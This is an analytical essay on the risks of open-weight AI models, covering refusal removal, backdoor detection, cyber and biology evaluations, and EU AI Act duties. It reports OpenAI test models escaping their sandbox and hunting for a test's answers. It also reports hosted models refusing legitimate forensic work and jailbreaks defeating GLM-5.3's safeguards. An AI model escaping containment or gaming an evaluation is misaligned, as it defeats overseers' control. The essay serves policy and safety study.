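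So there is good evidence that outsiders can find flaws in open models. Evidence that their work makes the models safer would also have to show that the developer corrected a dangerous flaw they found and that people then stopped using the flawed version. Companies may also lack a reason to act on what researchers find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about technical safeguards for open models but describes private companies' incentives to develop them as limited.

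The weights also leave several important questions unanswered.

| What an outsider wants to know | Are the weights enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| How the model responds to a given input | Yes | Enough computing power to run it |
| Whether someone can remove its safeguards | Yes, by trying to remove them | Expertise in fine-tuning |
| What data the developer trained it on | No | The data, or the developer's records |
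| Whether it has hidden behaviour | Sometimes | Training records, better detection methods |
| Who uses it, and for what | No | Hosts' logs, reports of incidents |

Hidden behaviour is the hardest of these to assess. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in its input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger by analysing a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But an attacker who knows how the method works can make it give a wrong result, and the paper does not fix one such weakness. One of the two models has 360 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 8,000 times as many. Access to weights can therefore expose a backdoor, but the result gives little assurance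 that anyone would find one in a frontier model.

Publishing the weights therefore lets outsiders learn more about the model, but everyone, including the developer, knows less about how it is used. Which kind of knowledge matters more depends on the danger. Researchers looking for bias in medical advice mainly need the model, while investigators trying to catch a fraud ring mainly need the usage logs.

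### Many eyes and old copies

Programmers have long said that more bugs are found when many people read the code. The letter's signers apply this idea to AI, arguing that open-source software showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Masnick adds that programmers have historically patched flaws in open software sooner, while flaws in secret code could stay open to attack much longer.

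The comparison with source code works only in part. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often see why it is wrong and write a better one. Nobody can read a model's 3 trillion weights that way. Researchers may find that a model gives dangerous answers but be unable to identify the weights responsible. To correct the answers, the developer usually has to train the model further, which may change its behaviour in other ways.

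An even bigger difference is that a fix doesn't automatically reach existing copies of an open model or the models others have fine-tuned from them. Suppose a developer learns that a certain question makes its model explain how to produce a toxin. It can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues note, the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

When a flaw in an open model is fixed, companies with a reputation to protect will often switch to the corrected version, but someone who wants to make a toxin will keep the old one. Flaws in ordinary software usually threaten the person who runs it, so they want the patch. When someone misuses a model, the person running it benefits from the flaw and other people suffer. The maxim that many eyes make bugs easy to find and fix is therefore more useful for mistakes that harm a model's users than for capabilities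 that help criminals.

Even users who would benefit from a fix can be slow to act. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as vulnerable. They searched public software projects on GitHub and found references to 3,757 of the models, or 22%. They saw no sign, in the recurring code patterns they analysed, that programmers had checked where a model came from or made it safe to load. One flagged model, a small text classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had switched to a safer file format.

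These flaws were in the models' files and structure, such as code that runs when someone loads the model, not in what the models had learned. A reference to a model in a project doesn't show that anyone was attacked, and the most frequently mentioned model was a test file. But a scanner can detect such flaws automatically, and changing the file format is far simpler than retraining a model. If public warnings fail to remove these models from use, such warnings will probably work no better against dangerous learned behaviour.

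### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders of open release can support their second argument with a July 2026 attack in which an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend.

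Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events using frontier models hosted by other companies. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in it left its systems. Hugging Face later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

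Some retellings give the open model more credit than Hugging Face did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect and respond to the breach. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis. It says AI helped it detect the attack, but does not name the model. It lists the steps that contained the attack, such as closing the vulnerability, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, without attributing them to any model.

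The attack came from a closed developer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had made the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, less likely to refuse cyber tasks. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software around their test environment, used it to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers. This supports the signers' claim that closed models can also fail dangerously, because keeping the weights private did not keep these models under control.

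Still, one incident can't show whether open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face had skilled staff and the hardware to run a large model, but many hospitals have neither. Developers of closed models can also give defenders special access, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted defenders. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Anthropic went further by giving selected organisations Mythos Preview before the public could use anything similar. An open release can't give defenders that head start, because attackers get the model on the same day.

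Special access depends on the vendor's approval, which a small organisation may not get in time, and it may require sending sensitive data to another company during an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also states that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The balance between attack and defence may differ between fields. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it before an attacker exploits it. Amodei fears that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Vaccine makers with the same model would still have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to billions of people. The letter's signers defend equal access with examples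 from cybersecurity and never mention biology.

Masnick thinks Amodei has offered little evidence that AI differs from earlier software, and calls the warning about viruses fear-mongering. The most useful evidence would compare how quickly attackers and defenders in the same field put a newly released model to use, and with what results, but neither side has produced it. Such a comparison would also have to consider marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do without it.

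### Competition and concentrated power

The third argument concerns the danger that a few companies could control a technology on which everyone depends. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Open weights let people without that money study such a model and build on it, including in poorer regions that might otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that keeping the weights of some models closed could concentrate large amounts of power, while publishing the weights of others could enable severe misuse.

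The heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter shows that customers already have alternatives to the closed American models. This competition can lower prices and make it harder for one company to dictate terms. Its defenders would need evidence that it also leads companies to make safer models, since it could just as easily lead them to test less so that they can release sooner.

Open release also spreads the use of models much more widely than the ability to make them. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI chip clusters and China about 15%. A company in Brazil can download and adapt a Kimi model, but it depends on Moonshot for the next one. If Beijing stopped open releases, the company's model would gradually fall behind newer ones, but the company could still use and improve its copy, unlike the customer of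 a closed service that shut down.

Competition from open models does less to limit the power of governments. A state can use every open model its rivals use and keep a better one for itself. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Open weights elsewhere would not prevent that, though they might make other countries less dependent on the state with the better model.

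David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, and other critics of safety rules warn that restrictions could make concentration worse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) makes a similar point, though it considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible. It adds that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

### A version that nobody can change

The evidence is strongest for the fourth argument. Vendors change and withdraw closed models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment. Someone who has downloaded an open model can run the same version for as long as they have the hardware.

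Governments can also make a vendor withdraw a model. In June 2026, a US export order restricted who could use Claude Fable 5 and another Anthropic model by nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically enforce such a rule on a shared cloud service. A business that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access, but would have kept a working copy if it had used a downloaded model.

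But if nobody can withdraw a user's copy of a model, nobody but the user can correct it. Users who run their own copy must also still trust the developer, who may have used poor training data or planted a backdoor. People who reach the largest models through a host depend on that host, which could change the model or stop offering it.

Users of open models nevertheless have more choice. They can test a new version before switching to it, stay with the old one, or move to another host. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to save their own copies where they can, because even an open model may disappear from its original page. They also warn that the same weights can produce different output on different hardware or software.

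Nobody can take an openly released model away from its users. This protects users against the vendor, but it doesn't protect other people whom a user might harm, because a criminal benefits from it as well as a hospital.

### Bans and duties

All four arguments count against a ban on open-weight models, because a ban would remove the benefits for everyone. They count much less against a duty to test a model before releasing it.

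Most outside inspection starts only after release, so it can add to earlier testing but cannot replace it. Developers could give outside evaluators the weights before release. Weights reveal little about training data or hidden behaviour, so people who value inspection have a reason to support documentation requirements for developers.

Defenders' need for good tools is an argument against long reviews, which could leave them with much weaker models than attackers have. It is also an argument against making developers remove all knowledge of hacking from their training data, since the model would then lack that knowledge for defenders who download it too.

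The benefits of a fixed version are an argument against requiring the developer to keep control after release, for example through a remote off switch, but not against testing beforehand. If anything, testing matters more when people may use the same version for years.

Competition is the main argument that can count against testing duties themselves, and its strength depends on what the tests cost and who pays. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That would help most small developers but not a start-up with a highly capable model, which is the kind of competitor Masnick wants to protect. Public funding for tests could help such a start-up. The letter's signers already ask for investment in shared evaluation tools, which would make a testing duty cheaper to meet. None of these measures requires a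 blanket exemption for open models, such as the one in the White House's review of new models.

When a regulator can refuse to approve a release, a duty has the same effect as a ban for any model that fails its tests, and all four arguments apply again. The regulator would have to weigh the benefits of publishing that model against its dangers. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but the report limits that judgement to models not capable enough to be dangerous. Someone has to test a frontier model to find out whether it is one of them.

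## Assessing the risk of a model that anyone can modify

Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer has to consider the model it trained and the versions other people could make from it. In a careful assessment, the developer identifies a threat and who might carry it out, and establishes what those people can already do. It tests the model as published and as a determined misuser might alter it. It then judges how much difference the release would make and decides whether to go ahead.

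Much of this procedure goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, and set out six steps for doing so:

- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
- establish how much risk exists without open models
- establish which defences already exist
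- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily defenders could respond
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found that six didn't cover them all. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made the world more dangerous, though this didn't make the studies wrong. The comparison also explained why the debate had been so bitter, since researchers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps.

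### Who would misuse the model

Many developers are vague about who might misuse their models. In April 2026 Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers for descriptions of people who might use a model for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Magic, an American start-up, was unusually specific, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

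Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and plenty of time, and a label like "low-resource" would hide this difference.

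The risk implied by a test result depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines could perhaps make that many attempts, but an intruder in a company's network probably couldn't do so without being noticed.

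Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they run the tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. This would stop a developer from choosing a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results. It would also show when two companies that seem to be measuring the same risk have assumed different attackers. But the taxonomy doesn't cover which attackers a developer should worry about, and Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

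Tse and colleagues use a simpler scheme in their November 2026 framework, with four types of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. Their main addition is that these actors can help one another. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer assessing the danger from ordinary users should therefore assume that those users will have tools made by experts.

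### What people can already do

An open model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but the same information may be available in a library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore insisted on comparing a model's risk with a baseline of what people can already find without it, and they worked through two cases to show how much this comparison matters.

The first case was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged that open models added little risk, because attackers already had such software, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. The second was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Here the added risk was considerable, because people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned model easily,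 and many such models ran on a phone. Defences were weak, and victims had already suffered.

The finding on security flaws dates from February 2024 and no longer describes the best open models. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so readers can now see which part of the argument to re-examine. This is a good reason to include the sixth step.

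The estimate of added risk can also depend on the baseline. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. A new open model of similar ability would therefore appear to add a lot of risk compared with internet search, but almost none compared with the models those novices used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, says it is still working on guidance for measuring such gains in performance and is taking comments on a draft until 22 February 2027.

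A more serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose an attacker using the best open model has a 5% chance of success, and developers may publish any model that raises this by no more than 2 percentage points. After ten releases, the chance could be 25% without any developer breaking the rule, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically.

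Comparing open models with closed ones has the same weakness. Buytaert, for example, proposes blocking a release if it would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do. Under that test, an open model that trails the closed frontier by a few months might never be blocked, however dangerous both became.

Still, marginal risk is the right measure of the effect of a single decision. If nine similar models are already public, withholding the tenth will protect few people and deprive many others of its benefits. Regulators also need a limit that doesn't move with each release, such as a level of help to attackers that no open model may exceed. Such a limit would be hard on whichever developer reached it first, since most of the risk would have come from earlier models. It would also need revision as defences improved.

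### The gpt-oss study

Developers used to assess open models mainly by counting how often they refused dangerous requests. This count is a poor guide to how a model will behave once someone has removed the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable.

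They then trained one version in biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, and the biology version also with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards.

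| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, sometimes by very little |
| Biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
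| Simulated network attacks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The extra training mattered far more in biology than in hacking. On one test about the stages of making a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the estimated score of human experts. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the published model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early, and training on a few hundred more challenges didn't fix these problems.

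According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's release decision depended on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could modify the model to reach what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions fell short. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well. OpenAI published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add slightly to biological risk.

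The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should have, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious training. But it may also have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and did not try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also set the threshold, did most of the testing and made the decision. SecureBio's involvement helps, but an outside auditor with the weights could have tried methods that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

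The study is most valuable for its method. Its reassuring results apply to a model from August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. The US government has since renamed it CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It evaluates both American and foreign systems, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

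| Model | Public release | CAISI's evaluation | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | Before the evaluation | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Before the evaluation | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
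| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted from 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, far behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosted from 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open model |

For its full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so the results don't depend on Z.ai's service. One of its cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

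GLM-5.2's safeguards worked only against obvious misuse. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when testers added a publicly known trick for evading refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, and says that its safeguard results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused. OpenAI's experience suggests that this omission matters more in biology than in hacking. Removing refusals from gpt-oss raised its score on one biology test from zero to above that of experts, but removing them will change little in hacking if a model already builds exploits when asked.

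*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closest to a test before release. It appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

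The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers, so the result applies only to small, badly protected systems. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

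The institutes tested Kimi K3 as a hosted model, and the way Moonshot ran it limited which tests they could perform. Early access to the weights would probably have avoided this.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. The joint assessment put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, three points above the figure in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Politics is another reason to read the results carefully. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", though a lag in performance doesn't show that. An agency that is also meant to promote American AI may well test fairly, but its findings are easier to trust when it publishes its methods and other testers report their own results.

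Several such results exist for GLM-5.3, all of which came after anyone could download the weights. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques that got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking.

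### Making safety survive modification

If people can train away a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of their training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When they tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over ten times as much as earlier protections added after training could resist. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

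Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more in larger models, so results from small models may be too optimistic.

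OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a subject from half the material on it. To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer probably has to remove nearly all the relevant material.

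Limiting a model's dangerous abilities by cutting its training data may be harder for hacking than for biology, because a model that writes good software needs to understand how software fails. Moonshot, for example, reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model's hacking ability was still not far from the frontier.

Other researchers try to protect a model after its main training. Some try to remove its knowledge of dangerous subjects, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored it. Others design safeguards intended to take almost as much effort to remove as retraining the model would. These have also proved fragile, and weak testing can make them look stronger than they are. A newer idea is to confine selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training and withhold those parts at release. A hospital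 could then use a model with general medical knowledge but no knowledge of virology. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard in the published model will last. Before release, the developer has to attack the safeguard with at least as much effort as it expects from someone determined to misuse the model, and base its release decision on the protection that remains.

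### Deciding whether to release

Tse and colleagues give the fullest account of how to use such results to decide whether to release a model. They consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three outweigh the last. A model that is too dangerous to release today could therefore be acceptable in two years if companies that make DNA to order had begun to screen their orders reliably by then. Under this framework, an open model also counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developers have few controls after release.

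The framework then sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided the altered versions people are likely to make are also acceptable. The developer should restrict the release of a yellow model or release it gradually, perhaps to vetted researchers first or only as a hosted service, and should suspend the release of a red one. The framework also calls for new tests after any material change to the model, its training or the tools it can use.

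This goes further than Kapoor and colleagues, who did not offer a way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. But Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Two developers could put a model in different zones given the same evidence. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. That may work now, but as the best closed models improve, a model well below their level could be more dangerous than anything available today.

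Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model, then opened its hosted service, and released the weights last. This order gave defenders some warning, but Fasano and colleagues soon showed that simple techniques could defeat the model's safeguards. The framework also doesn't report what test result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private, and an assessment can hold a developer to account only if some possible result would have stopped the release. OpenAI did name a level of capability in advance and assess whether gpt-oss could reach it.

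### What an assessment cannot show

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Anthropic had the same difficulty that month. Zhang recounts that it tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least monitor how people used the model.

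Testing may miss a model's risks because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, as Tse and colleagues note. Testers may also look for the wrong things. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

Even a perfect test would cover only the methods available when it was run. Published weights don't change, but the software used with them improves. Wallace and colleagues point to research in which better systems for dividing work among several AI agents made models more effective at cyberattacks. Someone could apply such a system to gpt-oss years after OpenAI assessed it. A developer can leave a margin of safety for this, but has little basis for deciding how large it should be.

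People can also combine models. An attacker might split a harmful project into parts, give the harmless-looking ones to a powerful closed model that would refuse the whole project, and use an open model without safeguards for the rest. Each developer could have tested its own model properly and found nothing alarming. An assessment could include some likely combinations, but not those with models that nobody has released yet.

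Some misuse will take forms that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known threats, because an assessor has to name a threat before measuring it. They also exclude AI takeover scenarios, which they consider speculative. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

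## Documentation and testing duties in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the testing that OpenAI chose to do on altered versions of gpt-oss. Since August 2025, the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied to any company that offers one in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or the model is free. Putting the weights in a public repository counts as offering the model. The duties fall on the developer that uploads them, which the Act calls the provider. China's main binding rules apply instead to companies that run AI services for the public.

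According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that, when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation. A model that can only play chess doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computation its training took.

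### What providers owe

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties, mostly on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds testing and security duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk that the most advanced models could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. The table follows the summary in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
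|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
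| Testing, including simulated attacks, and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

The Act lifts three duties for models released under a free licence, on the grounds that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides a good deal of transparency. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the Act still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

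The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* reproduces the Act's explanation that a model's transparency and open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse its provider. Publishing the weights lets outsiders study a dangerous capability but does not reduce it.

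A developer has to estimate the computation used for training before the main training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission to train or release the model. It has to assess risk continuously, and the guidelines suggest more thorough work before key decisions. For an open model, the most important decision is surely whether to publish the weights.

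Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to meet the duties.

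This creates a particular problem for open models. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time. A developer whose open model trails the closed frontier by several months could argue that it no longer qualifies, even if it matches a closed model that its maker recently considered too dangerous for general release. The Commission does not have to accept this argument, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the computation threshold. But because the legal test compares models with one another, it can miss a dangerous model that is not exceptional, which is also a weakness of marginal risk.

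### What counts as free and open source

The guidelines are not binding on courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence fails this test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 should pass easily.

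The developer may require credit, or require people who share altered versions to use the same terms. It may verify users for security reasons, as long as it doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example by country. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't target particular groups.

A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, directly or indirectly. This includes charging businesses but not academics, requiring users to buy support to get access, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid access or advertisements. Optional paid services are acceptable, so a company like Moonshot could sell hosted access to a model and still qualify if its licence and published information met the other conditions. These conditions are for the AI Act only,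 and a court could reach a different answer under the Product Liability Directive.

Finally, the developer must publish enough information about the model, including its capabilities and limitations, for people to use it. This requirement relies on the kind of public description that developers already post with their models.

### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into the original.

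Suppose a developer trains an open model with 5×10²⁴ operations and publishes it under a qualifying licence. The one-third threshold is then about 1.67×10²⁴ operations, so a fine-tuner that uses 10²⁴ stays below it, while one that uses 2×10²⁴ exceeds it. The Commission counts the computation behind inherited weights, so the second fine-tuner's model totals 7×10²⁴ operations. The Act does not presume systemic risk, because this total is below 10²⁵.

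If the developer published another model under the same licence, but trained it with 3×10²⁵ operations, the licence would no longer exempt the developer from any duties. The threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider would rise to 10²⁵ operations, so neither of the two fine-tuners would become a provider by using the same number of operations on this model as before.

| Who | Share of the original computation | What they owe under these rules |
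|---|---|---|
| Developer of the 5×10²⁴ model | – | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Fine-tuner using 10²⁴ on that model | 20% | Nothing |
| Fine-tuner using 2×10²⁴ on that model | 40% | Copyright policy and training summary for the new data; documentation of the changes and an EU representative where needed, unless its own release is free and open source |
| Developer of the 3×10²⁵ model | – | Every duty in the first table |
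| Either fine-tuner, working on the 3×10²⁵ model | 3% or 7% | Nothing |

A fine-tuner with no duties under these rules may still have other duties under the Act if it builds a product, such as a system for screening job applicants.

The first fine-tuner avoids becoming a provider only if it knows or can estimate how much computation the original model took. Otherwise, the threshold drops to one third of 10²³, fifty times lower, and the fine-tuner becomes a provider. Exempt developers have no duty to publish the figure, but open developers could save the people who build on their models a lot of trouble by publishing it.

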